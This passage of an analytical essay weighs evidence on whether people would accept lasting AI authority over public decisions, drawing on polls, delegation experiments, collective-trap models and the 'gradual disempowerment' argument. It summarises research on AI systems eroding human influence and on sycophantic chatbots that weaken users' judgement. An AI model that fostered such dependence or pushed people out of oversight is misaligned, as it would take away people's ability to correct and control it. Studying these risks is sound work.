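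None of these cases involved a system that could outperform its overseers at most tasks. Waymo's cars are better than people at avoiding injuries on city streets, but a highway patrol officer can still see when one is driving where it shouldn't. Stockholm's residents could compare the roads with and without the charge, and officials could switch it off and leave the city much as it had been. If an AI system ran a government department better than any official could, people might have to rely on the system itself to learn how well it was performing, and after a few years there might be no staff left who could take the work back. Voters might still come to support such an arrangement, but they would have much less evidence to judge it by than Stockholm's voters had after seven months of the charge.

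## Surveys and experiments on AI in public authority

No lasting arrangement between humans and AI exists yet, so researchers can't poll people who live under one. The closest they can get is to ask about AI in government, courts and the armed forces. People can't opt out of their tax office's decisions or of laws they oppose. Large majorities of Americans want a legal right to deal with a human in such settings, and want humans to decide on lethal force. But about half of the Europeans in one survey would give seats in parliament to an algorithm, and in one experiment most people chose an algorithm over a person to divide their earnings.

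Questions about AI in public authority are an imperfect substitute for questions about giving AI lasting control. Most concern a single kind of decision, and voters could usually elect a government that would remove the AI, so people might be warier of a lasting arrangement than of anything in these polls.

### Keeping a human within reach

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University designed a survey of 2,122 US adults, which SurveyUSA ran online from 29 April to 4 May 2026. The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026) reports that over 70% wanted a legal right to deal with a person instead of an algorithm. The share was about 73% for government, 74% for education and essential services, 76% for legal proceedings, and 79% both for medical and mental health care and for cases in which an AI "decides against you".

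According to Daily Caller News Foundation's *Americans Really Want More AI Regulations*, 80% of skilled daily users were optimistic about AI, compared with 24% of people who had tried it only a handful of times. The researchers were surprised that daily users also wanted regulation.

A right to a human does not require humans to make every decision. Suppose an AI system processes 100 benefit claims and grants 90. If each of the ten people refused can ask an official to review the decision, the right is met even though no human saw most of the claims. Many respondents might accept that, including some of the large majority who told Rutgers that AI should not make the final decision on parole or loans. They want a way out of the AI's decision, which a lasting arrangement might not offer.

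People also care what sort of task the AI would do. *Support for AI in Public Administration* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026) found that people in the UK and Japan were relatively open to AI in routine administration but less so when decisions were complex or left room for discretion. A 2020 experiment in Japan, reviewed in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), found that people trusted a government chatbot for parents less than one for sorting rubbish.

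Lethal force is at the far end of that range. In the Morning Consult poll, 79% of Americans wanted a human always to make the final decision, including 81% of both Democrats and Republicans. The company surveyed 1,976 adults online on 25 February 2026 for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. In the same poll, 75% said AI was not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. At least 54% must have agreed with both statements, although "always" suggests a permanent rule and "not yet" a temporary one. The poll doesn't show whether, if AI became reliable, these people would still want a human to make the final decision.

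Respondents agreed much less about which humans should be in charge. When asked whom they trusted on AI decisions, 22% chose an independent scientific or ethics board, more than chose any other group. The military and AI companies each got 14%, and 25% weren't sure.

### Algorithms in parliament

In January 2021, IE University in Spain surveyed 2,769 adults in nine European countries, the United States and China. It asked how they would feel about "reducing the number of national parliamentarians" and handing the seats to an AI algorithm "that would have access to your data to maximise your interests". According to the Center for the Governance of Change's *European Tech Insights 2021* (2021), 51% of Europeans were in favour, though only 16% strongly. Support was 75% in China and 40% in the United States.

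The question's wording makes the proposal attractive by stating that the algorithm would serve respondents' interests, which is one of the main things they might doubt, and by including a cut in the number of politicians. It also doesn't specify how many seats the algorithm would get. If it had 10 of 300 seats, the human members could always outvote it. The center's summary describes the result as support for "replacing their parliamentarians with algorithms", which is a much bigger change than the one in the question.

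An earlier survey by the same center came closer to asking about replacing politicians. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) reports that a quarter of 2,500 adults in seven European countries would prefer AI to make policy decisions instead of politicians. Six of those countries were also in the 2021 survey, where their average support for algorithms in parliament was about 50%. The change of question is a likelier explanation for the difference than a doubling of support in two years.

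Other surveys suggest that people are fairly willing to give AI a share of political power that humans can outvote, but much less willing to give it all of that power. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which over 60% of participants would approve of a system that gave AI 25% of the weight in decisions and politicians 75%. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara asked 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan about AI helping members of parliament and AI deciding instead of them. Support was higher for AI helping in both countries, and 80% of the British respondents opposed AI making the decisions, according to Pressat's *As the UK government expands its use of AI*.

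Voters have occasionally been able to act on such opinions. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* describes several AI politicians that drew media attention but few votes. In Tama City, a Tokyo suburb of 150,000 people, an "AI mayor" lost support after its first election and received 516 votes in 2022. This is weak evidence about AI, because most novelty candidates do badly, but it is a reason not to assume that the 51% would vote for what they told pollsters they favoured.

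### Better decisions, but not on my behalf

The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that gathers public views on AI, runs online discussions called Global Dialogues. The fourth round had 1,052 participants in 68 countries. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that 58% trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, compared with 28% for elected officials. About 38% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than government representatives (37% according to Zarinah Agnew, the project's research director). The project's review of the year, *Democracy and AI* (2025), gives 58% for a very similar statement about local representatives, which may be a mix-up with the figure for trust in chatbots.

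In the ninth round of the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, which had 1,103 participants in 69 countries, 36.6% thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. But when participants chose how they would most like their community to make decisions, only 3.7% wanted an AI to decide for them. So at least 89% of those who thought AI could do better than their representatives preferred another arrangement. The most popular option, chosen by 49.7% of all participants, was for people to decide with an AI helping them understand the issues.

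Only 8.4% wanted a human to decide for them, so most participants rejected delegation to humans as well as to AI. This is consistent with the control premium that people pay in experiments. However, few citizens can decide most public questions themselves, because those questions include the details of thousands of pages of regulations. The survey doesn't show whether participants who wanted to decide for themselves would choose a human or an AI if they had to delegate. Among the few who did choose a delegate, about twice as many chose a human as chose an AI.

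In the question that comes closest to addressing a lasting arrangement, people were asked to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even then, 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence. If they meant what they said, better performance alone would not change their minds. One popular explanation was that humans should decide because the decisions affect them.

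The project doesn't present Global Dialogues as a representative poll. It recruited the ninth round's participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and 67% of them were under 35. In the IE University survey, younger Europeans favoured algorithms in parliament more than people over 55 did, so a representative sample might well reject AI rule-making by a wider margin.

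### Who should divide the money

An experiment can put people under an AI's authority for an hour instead of only describing it to them, as a survey does. For *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) recruited 212 people in Germany, nearly all of them students. Of these, 20 became decision-makers, and the other 192 first earned tokens worth real money through luck in a coin toss, effort in counting zeros, and talent in solving a puzzle from an intelligence test.

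The researchers then paired the earners and showed them what each had earned. A third party would decide whether to redistribute the tokens, and each person chose whether that third party should be a human or an algorithm. If the two disagreed, one person's choice was picked at random. Participants did this six times with different partners and learned the outcomes only at the end.

The human was a stranger who was paid a flat fee and told to be fair. The algorithm imitated 506 people surveyed earlier. For example, when one person had earned 100 tokens by effort and the other none, 76% of those surveyed had left the split unchanged, so the algorithm had a 76% chance of doing the same. Participants knew that the algorithm drew on several hundred people's views of fairness.

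Participants chose the algorithm over the human in about 64% of cases. Those who had earned more than their partner through effort or talent were somewhat more likely to choose the human, perhaps because they expected a person to respect what they had earned.

Participants then rated each decision on seven-point scales for fairness and for how happy they were with it. Human decisions scored about a quarter of a point higher on both, after adjustment for how the decision had affected the participant. Whether a human or the algorithm had decided, participants rated a decision about 1.4 points less fair if it followed no consistent principle, such as one that left coin-toss winnings alone but split what somebody had earned by effort. The algorithm made such decisions 13% of the time and the humans 3%, because the algorithm treated each type of token separately.

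The quarter-point gap in satisfaction already takes the algorithm's inconsistency into account, so greater consistency alone would probably not close it, although Chugunova and Luhan think it probably would. Participants made all six choices before seeing any results, so it is unknown whether they would have kept choosing the algorithm.

The experiment is good evidence that people don't automatically object to an algorithm with power over them, even on a question of fairness. But participants could not keep the decision for themselves, they earned less than €9 on average, and the human alternative was one anonymous student. The algorithm also represented the opinions of hundreds of people, so some participants may have chosen it because they preferred the judgment of many humans to that of one, as they might prefer a jury to a single judge.

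### Distrust of officials

People who favour AI in government may mainly want to be rid of the people who govern them now. Sharecast's *Over 50% of Europeans want to replace lawmakers with AI* (2021) reports that Oscar Jonsson, academic director of the IE University center, blamed the 2021 survey result on a decades-long decline in belief in democracy. Europeans in the survey ranked ending corruption as the most important step for restoring their faith in democracy.

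If distrust of politicians is the reason, support should be lower when the AI would replace someone else. Survey respondents also said whether they would rather have a human or an AI decide on their social welfare payments, which allows a rough check.

| Country | In favour of giving seats to an algorithm | Would rather have AI decide their welfare payments |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 66% | 41% |
| Italy | 59% | 37% |
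| Estonia | 56% | 37% |
| Poland | 55% | 31% |
| France | 52% | 24% |
| Sweden | 47% | 32% |
| Germany | 46% | 24% |
| Netherlands | 44% | 22% |
| UK | 31% | 22% |

Support was lower for welfare payments in every country, even though respondents were told before that question that AI is often more accurate than humans. On average, at least 21% of Europeans must have favoured algorithms in parliament but wanted a human to handle their own payments. This suggests some hostility to politicians in particular, although respondents also had to choose directly between a human and AI in the welfare question, but not in the parliament question.

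The two columns are fairly closely correlated (0.83). Spaniards and Italians may distrust civil servants as well as politicians, or may like AI more than the British do. Country averages can't distinguish these explanations.

In the study of AI in the British and Japanese parliaments, individuals who trusted their government more were more accepting of AI, which is the opposite of what the distrust explanation predicts. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* likewise cites a 2024 study in Thailand in which trust in government AI depended largely on trust in the government. This makes sense if people think about who would choose and supervise the system, since someone who believes ministers are corrupt has little reason to expect them to choose a fair one.

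People who distrust elected officials don't necessarily think AI would make better decisions. In the fourth Global Dialogue, 72% of participants did not say they trusted elected officials, but only about 38% thought AI could make better decisions than government representatives. At least a third of participants therefore neither said they trusted officials nor thought AI would do better.

Chugunova and Luhan tested whether fear of a biased human decision-maker leads people to choose an algorithm instead. Participants first picked their favourite of two paintings, a trivial choice that can lead people to favour others who picked the same one. In one version, the human decision-maker could see who had picked which painting and so could favour one side. Participants rated decisions in that version as less fair, so they had noticed the possible bias, but they chose the algorithm about as often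 (63.9%, compared with 63.3% when the choices were secret). A shared taste in paintings is a weak source of bias compared with political party or race, so fear of more serious discrimination could still lead people to prefer an algorithm.

Distrust therefore seems to be a better explanation of why people rate AI above politicians than of who would accept an AI run by the state. If so, some of the support for AI in politics could be short-lived, because voters are comparing today's politicians, whose failures they know, with an AI that has never governed. They could blame an AI system for their taxes once it had set them for five years.

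### Irreversible dependence and experience

None of these surveys and experiments follow people who have lived under automated public decisions. Such people may still have been hard to find in large numbers in 2025. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, published that year, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr described direct experience of AI-run government services as rare. They tried to approximate the effects of that experience by telling people what they might later learn from it.

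The 1,198 British participants read short descriptions of how the state handles tax, welfare and bail. Some read about human officials, and others about AI that handled routine work with clear benefits. The rest read about the same benefits and one of three drawbacks: the state would become irreversibly dependent on the AI, people could not properly challenge its decisions, or nobody could see how it reached them.

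When people read only about benefits, their average trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but their sense of losing control also rose, from 4.14 to about 4.5. So people can think an AI makes their government work better and still feel they have less say over it.

Among participants who also read about irreversible dependence, the sense of losing control rose to 5.43, and trust fell below its level with human officials. Between 66% and 71% of participants wanted the state to use less AI, depending on which drawback they read about. This is the most direct evidence of how people respond to something like a lasting arrangement, and their response was clearly unfavourable.

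However, the other two drawbacks had almost the same effect on the sense of control (5.36 and 5.43), so people may have been reacting to any serious criticism of AI rather than to irreversibility. Wuttke and colleagues also didn't ask anyone to read about the drawbacks of human officials, who can be hard to challenge too. In a fairer comparison, some participants would read about a slow office that loses files and takes a year to hear an appeal.

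Wuttke and colleagues worry that early gains from AI in government could lead to wider use, and that the public could then turn against it when people learn what they have given up. That is possible, but people who lived with such a system would also learn how long they waited for a decision and whether their appeals worked. As with Stockholm's congestion charge, people's opinions after hearing the arguments may be a poor guide to their opinions after a trial.

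## Whether individual choices reveal what people would accept together

A lasting arrangement between humans and AI would bind everybody, but nearly all recorded behaviour shows individuals choosing what to delegate on their own behalf. Even a complete record of these choices could mislead a forecaster, because people can each prefer to delegate and still all prefer a rule that limits delegation. Whether this is true of AI depends mainly on how much one person's delegation harms everyone else, which usage records don't measure.

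### The case for forecasting from behaviour

People who make real choices have something to lose, unlike poll respondents, and they often know more. A programmer who has used an agent for a month has seen what it gets wrong, while a poll respondent may be picturing a chatbot he tried two years ago.

People's choices also help create the arrangement they are used to predict. If a firm's accountants leave the books to an agent, the firm may stop training juniors, and in ten years it may have nobody who can do the books by hand. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this loss of skill can begin before AI takes over a task, because firms and workers who expect the change have less reason to invest in human skills. The rise in automatic approval among experienced programmers could become hard to reverse in the same way, without people ever deciding on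 it together.

People often don't do what they say they intend to do. Beshears and colleagues describe a company where two-thirds of surveyed employees said they were saving too little for retirement. A third of those employees planned to save more within the next two months, but almost none of them did.

### When behaviour might change

Beshears and colleagues want to identify people's true interests, which is different from predicting their choices, since someone who makes the same mistake every month is easy to predict. They list five signs that a choice may not reflect what a person wants: the person accepted a default, the options were complicated, the person had little experience of the results, someone was marketing the product, or the costs and benefits came at different times. But these signs also suggest when the choice might change.

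Consumer AI agents can have all five of these features. An agent may be switched on by default, have terms that few people read, and come from a company that advertises it heavily. Its users have not yet experienced the long-term effects. They get the convenience immediately, while any loss of skill or control comes later.

Timing alone can make a person's poll answers and behaviour disagree for years. Suppose that learning to check an agent's work would take a man 4 units of effort now and bring him 6 units of benefit later, and that he counts anything not immediate at half its value. If a pollster asks about doing it next year, he halves both numbers, sees a net benefit of 1, and is in favour. When the day comes, he compares the full 4 with half of 6, sees a net loss of 1, and decides against it. Beshears and colleagues use these numbers to show how one person can have two competing sets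 of revealed preferences. A law that takes effect in two years would let him commit in advance, so he might vote in line with his poll answer even though he never acts that way on his own.

One of their remedies is to remove the default. When firms required new employees to say whether they wanted to join the savings plan, enrolment was between the rates under automatic enrolment and non-enrolment by default, slightly closer to the former. An AI company could likewise require every new user to choose between approving each action and automatic approval. If most chose automatic approval, and chose it again when asked a year later, the case for forecasting from behaviour would be much stronger.

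Beshears and colleagues also give more weight to the choices of experienced people, because beginners make mistakes that they later learn to avoid. New credit card holders, for example, pay four times as much in fees as people who have had a card for years. But a cardholder gets a bill soon after paying late, while someone who relies on an agent for legal or financial decisions may wait years for comparable feedback. Experience with the agent would therefore not necessarily make her choices better informed.

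### The case for forecasting from polls

If a lasting arrangement comes about through a law or a referendum, people will choose it as citizens, and they may choose differently in that role than they do as consumers. In *The Economy of the Earth*, a work of environmental philosophy, Sagoff distinguishes the consumer, who pursues her own goals, from the citizen, who considers the good of the community. He asked students about a plan for a ski resort in a California wilderness. Far more of them expected to visit the resort than the untouched wilderness, but nearly all of them opposed building it, so anyone predicting their votes from their holiday plans alone would have been wrong.

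Similarly, a woman might write her job applications with AI and still vote for a law that requires a human to read them. Her choices would be consistent, because the first is about how to get a job under the present rules and the second is about what the rules should be.

In *Citizens, Consumers and the Environment* (1994), Russell Keat accepts many of Sagoff's arguments but thinks the real conflict is between shared cultural values, some about nature and others about consumption, and that people have to settle it as citizens. If he is right, voters won't automatically favour restraint. They may care about shorter waiting lists and cheaper services as well as human control, and vote for more AI.

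Support for some kind of limit on AI is broad. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in seven countries in which people rated different designs for regulating AI. Even the less popular designs scored above the midpoint of a seven-point scale, and neither political ideology nor trust in government affected support for regulation. These results make it less likely that the majorities depend on one attractive proposal, but a forecaster can't infer from them how much convenience people would give up for any of the designs.

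Polls also predict policy only if people can act on their opinions, as Stockholm's residents and opponents of genetically modified food could. But voters who want human control of AI may have to choose between two parties that disagree mostly about taxes, and the companies that sell AI may care more than anyone else about the details of the law.

### One hundred people and a limit

In a small model, the same preferences can lead everyone to delegate and also to support a limit on delegation. Each of 100 people can gain 3 by delegating a task to AI, but each person who delegates leaves all 100, including themselves, worse off by 0.05. Delegating therefore gives a person a net gain of 3 − 0.05 = 2.95, no matter how many others do it, so everybody delegates.

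If *k* people delegate, each of them ends up with 3 − 0.05*k*, and everyone else ends up with −0.05*k*:

| Number who delegate | Each delegator ends with | Everyone else ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 20 | 2.00 | −1.00 |
| 55 | 0.25 | −2.75 |
| 60 | 0 | −3.00 |
| 100 | −2.00 | – |

When everybody delegates, each person is 2 units worse off than if nobody had. A person who refused alone would be even worse off, at −4.95, because they would still bear the cost of the other 99 delegating. Usage records would therefore show 100% adoption, even though 100% of people polled would support a binding ban, since it would raise everyone from −2 to 0.

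The result of a vote on a ban also depends on when it is held. Suppose 55 of 100 people have delegated, and each voter compares a ban only with how things stand that day. The 55 delegators would each lose 0.25 from a ban and the other 45 would each gain 2.75, so the ban would fail by 55 votes to 45. It would have passed by 80 to 20 when only 20 people had delegated, and it would pass unanimously once all 100 had. If voters could see at the start that everyone would end up delegating, they would all vote for the ban then.

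With a smaller harm, the conflict disappears. At 0.02 per delegator, universal delegation does 2 of harm to each person and gives each of them 3, so everyone ends up 1 ahead and would oppose a ban. With no harm, everyone ends up 3 ahead. At 0.03, the gain and the harm are equal. Above that, everyone is better off with a ban, but it is still in each person's interest to delegate until the harm per delegator reaches 3.

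So people behave the same way whether the harm is 0, 0.02 or 0.05, although they would oppose a limit in the first two cases and support it in the third. Polls can show whether people support a limit, but the answers depend on how much harm people believe there is. If the true harm were 0.02 and people believed it was 0.05, they would vote for a ban that left each of them 1 unit worse off. A poll would predict that vote correctly, though support might not last once people learned the true figure.

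Researchers have derived similar traps for particular uses of AI. *Collaborating with GenAI* (2025) proves that a group can end up with a much worse result when its members are allowed to use AI, even if AI improves each member's contribution only negligibly, because they may stop making an effort. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) derives a collective loss that arises when AI output gets into the data used to train later models. These results show that a trap is possible. The harm from ordinary delegation, such as letting an agent book a flight, still has to be measured, and for many tasks it may be close to zero.

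### Social media and self-driving cars

The closest real example of the model is social media. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked US college students how much money they would need to deactivate their TikTok accounts for four weeks while other people kept theirs. Users needed $55 on average. When asked about deactivating the accounts of all participating students at their university, including their own, users would have paid an average of $24 to make it happen. For Instagram, users needed an average of $47 to leave by themselves and would have paid $6 for all participating students to leave.

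These students were giving up their own accounts and possibly money. The researchers said they would carry out the mass deactivation if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, and Instagram users put the chance of that at about 45%. So people can still prefer a collective limit when it requires a sacrifice from them, at least a small one for four weeks.

The limit would have needed to be enforced, though. Even when students assumed that the other participants had been paid to leave TikTok, they needed $39 on average to leave. This is less than $55 because an app is less useful when fewer friends are on it, but most students would still have wanted to use it.

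Bursztyn and colleagues also asked students about smartphone map apps, and the students wanted to keep them for everyone. This suggests the other answers did not come from a general dislike of technology. People who stay off TikTok may feel excluded when their friends are on it, but people without a map app lose little when others have one. Many uses of AI are probably more like maps, though job applications and coursework may be more like TikTok, because people who don't use AI compete with people who do.

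Only 57% of the people who began the TikTok survey, and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey, chose to take part in the deactivation study. The others may have been more attached to the apps, so the results don't show that most students would support a ban.

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) found a similar gap between what people want for everyone and what they want for themselves. It reports six online surveys about self-driving cars that would sacrifice their own passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians. In the first, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, participants imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy two kinds of car, from 1 to 100. The median was 19 for a car that would sacrifice them and 50 for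 one that would protect them.

In another survey, participants divided 100 points among different ways of programming a car. The median participant gave the self-sacrificing program 50 points for use in other people's cars, but only 33 as one to buy. As in the 100-person model, people would like others to make a sacrifice that they would rather avoid themselves.

Unlike the people in the model, these participants leaned, on average, against legally enforcing the sacrifice, even when it would save ten lives. The median likelihood of considering buying one of the cars was 59 out of 100 without such regulation and 21 with it. People can therefore agree that a practice would be better for everyone and still reject a law requiring it.

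For AI, this means a poll about what would be best for society could badly mispredict a referendum. Pollsters need to ask about the rule itself, including what it would forbid the respondent to do. The surveys compare one kind of stated preference with another, since nobody in them bought a car. Bonnefon and colleagues also warn that these opinions concerned a very new issue and might not last.

### Many small handovers

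The 100 people in the model can impose a limit whenever they agree on one. Kulveit and colleagues argue that delegating to AI could gradually remove this ability without anyone deciding to give it up.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well at present because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human labour. A government that depends on taxpayers, soldiers and officials can't ignore all of them for long. If AI does most of the work and generates most of the tax revenue, the government needs its citizens less, and their votes and protests may carry less weight. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on the public.

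Competition would drive the process. A firm that insists on human review may lose customers to a faster rival, so it drops the review. A ministry adopts AI to clear its backlog, and an army adopts it because another army has. Companies that profit from these changes can spend their profits lobbying for more of them, so a loss of human influence in one area spreads to others. Elected politicians might still pass laws while relying on AI to work out what the laws should say. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be an effectively irreversible loss of human influence.

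If they are right, polls could accurately show large majorities for human control at every stage and still predict the outcome badly. Records of how people use AI would predict it better, even though no user had chosen that outcome.

The reply *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, posted on the Alignment Forum, disputes that humans as a whole would lose power if AI systems did what their owners wanted. If AI replaces human labour, the income goes to the owners of capital, who are people, and governments can tax it. The likelier danger, then, is that a small group of owners and officials becomes extremely powerful. This is a serious objection to the claim that everyone would lose control, but it has less bearing on whether the public would have accepted the outcome, because most people would lose influence either way.

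The same reply argues that people could respond to problems as they emerged, with help from AI, and that refusing to hand over decisions might be a mistake if AI were more competent than people and reliably served their interests. In that case, the harm in the model could be small or even negative, and a majority might knowingly choose to hand over the decisions.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios in which people gradually lose control include feedback that makes the risks worse but leave out conflict and collective action, such as protests, political movements and laws that could slow or reverse the loss. Expectations can also have large effects, as when depositors ruin a sound bank because they expect it to fail. Fear of losing control might therefore cause a backlash long before people had lost it.

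These objections give reasons to doubt a smooth slide into dependence, but they rely on people noticing the harm and coordinating. Governments have understood climate change for decades without cutting emissions as fast as most of them say is necessary. People may also like the interactions that weaken their judgement. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs of weakened judgement, such as users apparently sending personal messages that the AI had written for them in full. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but the potential for disempowerment became more common over time, and users gave higher ratings to interactions with more of it.

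Researchers could test the claim about competition fairly soon. If firms that keep human review of important decisions hold their market share for years, the pressure is weaker than Kulveit and colleagues suppose. If such firms lose out, or drop the review and can't restore it after a scandal, the argument becomes more convincing. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and how much money AI spends unsupervised. Researchers could also record how often institutions take decisions back from AI, because frequent reversals would support Jedlička's view.

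### A trial and a permanent grant

People who delegate to an AI today can usually stop, and being able to stop can be worth more than the delegation. Suppose a town is considering having an AI system run its benefits office for ten years. Residents think the system is equally likely to be 10 units a year better than the current officials or 12 units a year worse.

If the town can't cancel, it will end up with either +100 or −120, for an average of −10. If it can cancel after the first year, a good system still brings +100 but a bad one brings only −12, for an average of +44. Residents who care only about the expected result would vote for the trial and against the permanent contract, so their support for the trial would not be evidence that they would accept the permanent contract.

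In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) developed this kind of reasoning for environmental decisions. Quasi-option value is economists' term for the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The OECD explains that it depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. Residents would gain nothing from a trial if they already knew how good the AI was, and little if a year was too short to reveal its faults.

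A trial can become permanent without a further decision. Suppose the town dismisses its officials, and rebuilding the office would cost 60. The town would still cancel a bad system after a year, but the trial's average value would fall from 44 to 14. If rebuilding cost more than the 108 the town would lose over nine more years of the bad system, it would keep a system it regretted. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes this process in government, where delegation reduces people's ability to do the work and eventually to contest decisions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it, so temporary dependence doesn't count.

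People may not give irreversibility this much weight. In Wuttke and colleagues' experiment, other drawbacks of AI in government had almost the same effect as irreversibility. And if people give as little weight to later problems as the man who never learns to check his agent's work, they may accept something permanent because the first year looks good.

An experiment could settle part of this question by offering the same AI bookkeeping service to two random groups, letting one cancel at any time and requiring the other to commit for three years. If far fewer people in the second group signed up, today's records of use would overstate what people would accept as a lasting arrangement. If sign-ups were about equal, the difficulty of reversing a choice would be less of a reason to doubt forecasts based on behaviour, at least for household services. Elections and courts would need a separate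 test, because a household that regrets its contract still has a government that could change the law, and that remedy might be missing if AI ran elections and courts.

### Preferences that change with use

By 2040, the people whose acceptance is being forecast will have lived with AI for many years. Wheeler and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents may change their preferences once they experience real errors and benefits, and suggest following people over time to see whether they keep the same limits on AI's authority.

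There is already some evidence that people's choices about emotional support change with experience. In two experiments from *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), Shi, Fang and colleagues had participants choose whether to discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to a human. The assignment affected this choice whichever partner people had originally wanted.

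However, most of the gap seems to have come from the conversations with humans. Judging by the group sizes that Shi and colleagues report, about 68% of the people assigned to an AI had originally wanted one, and talking to it raised that share by only about two points. Among those assigned to a human, about 62% had originally wanted an AI, and that share fell by roughly 17 points after the conversation. The comparison is approximate, partly because the later question specified a human stranger, but it suggests that preferences may depend as much on how often people deal with one another as on how often they use AI. If AI replaced most clerks, advisers and officials, people would have fewer encounters that might change their minds in favour of humans.

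Longer studies also found changes. Shi and colleagues had 981 people talk to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. The participants' preferences moved from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) takes its title from the main finding of a three-week experiment with 1,400 US adults.

Some of this change is learning. Participants who talked to an AI for five minutes found it more supportive than they had expected, and a forecaster can allow for such corrections by telling poll respondents how well AI performs. It is harder to allow for changes in what people enjoy or find difficult to give up. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed up 114 adults a year after asking why they used AI. People with stronger motives of any kind, including practical ones,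 later reported more trouble controlling their use, mainly because they had turned to AI to manage their feelings. The researchers measured this trouble only once, so they can't show that it grew, but the finding is a reason not to treat continued use as approval.

These studies all concern conversation, and someone who prefers to confide in a chatbot may still want a human judge. So far, Americans' wish for more control over AI has also grown alongside chatbot use.

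A better test would be to give a capable AI agent to a random half of a large group for two years and regularly ask the whole group about AI in courts, welfare offices and parliament. If the people with agents became more willing to let AI decide without review, today's polls would understate later acceptance. If they delegated more of their own errands but gave the same answers about public decisions as those without agents, the polls would be a safer guide to later acceptance. The group would have to include people who didn't want an agent, because Shi and colleagues found a clear preference for AI support over human support only among participants who had chosen AI.
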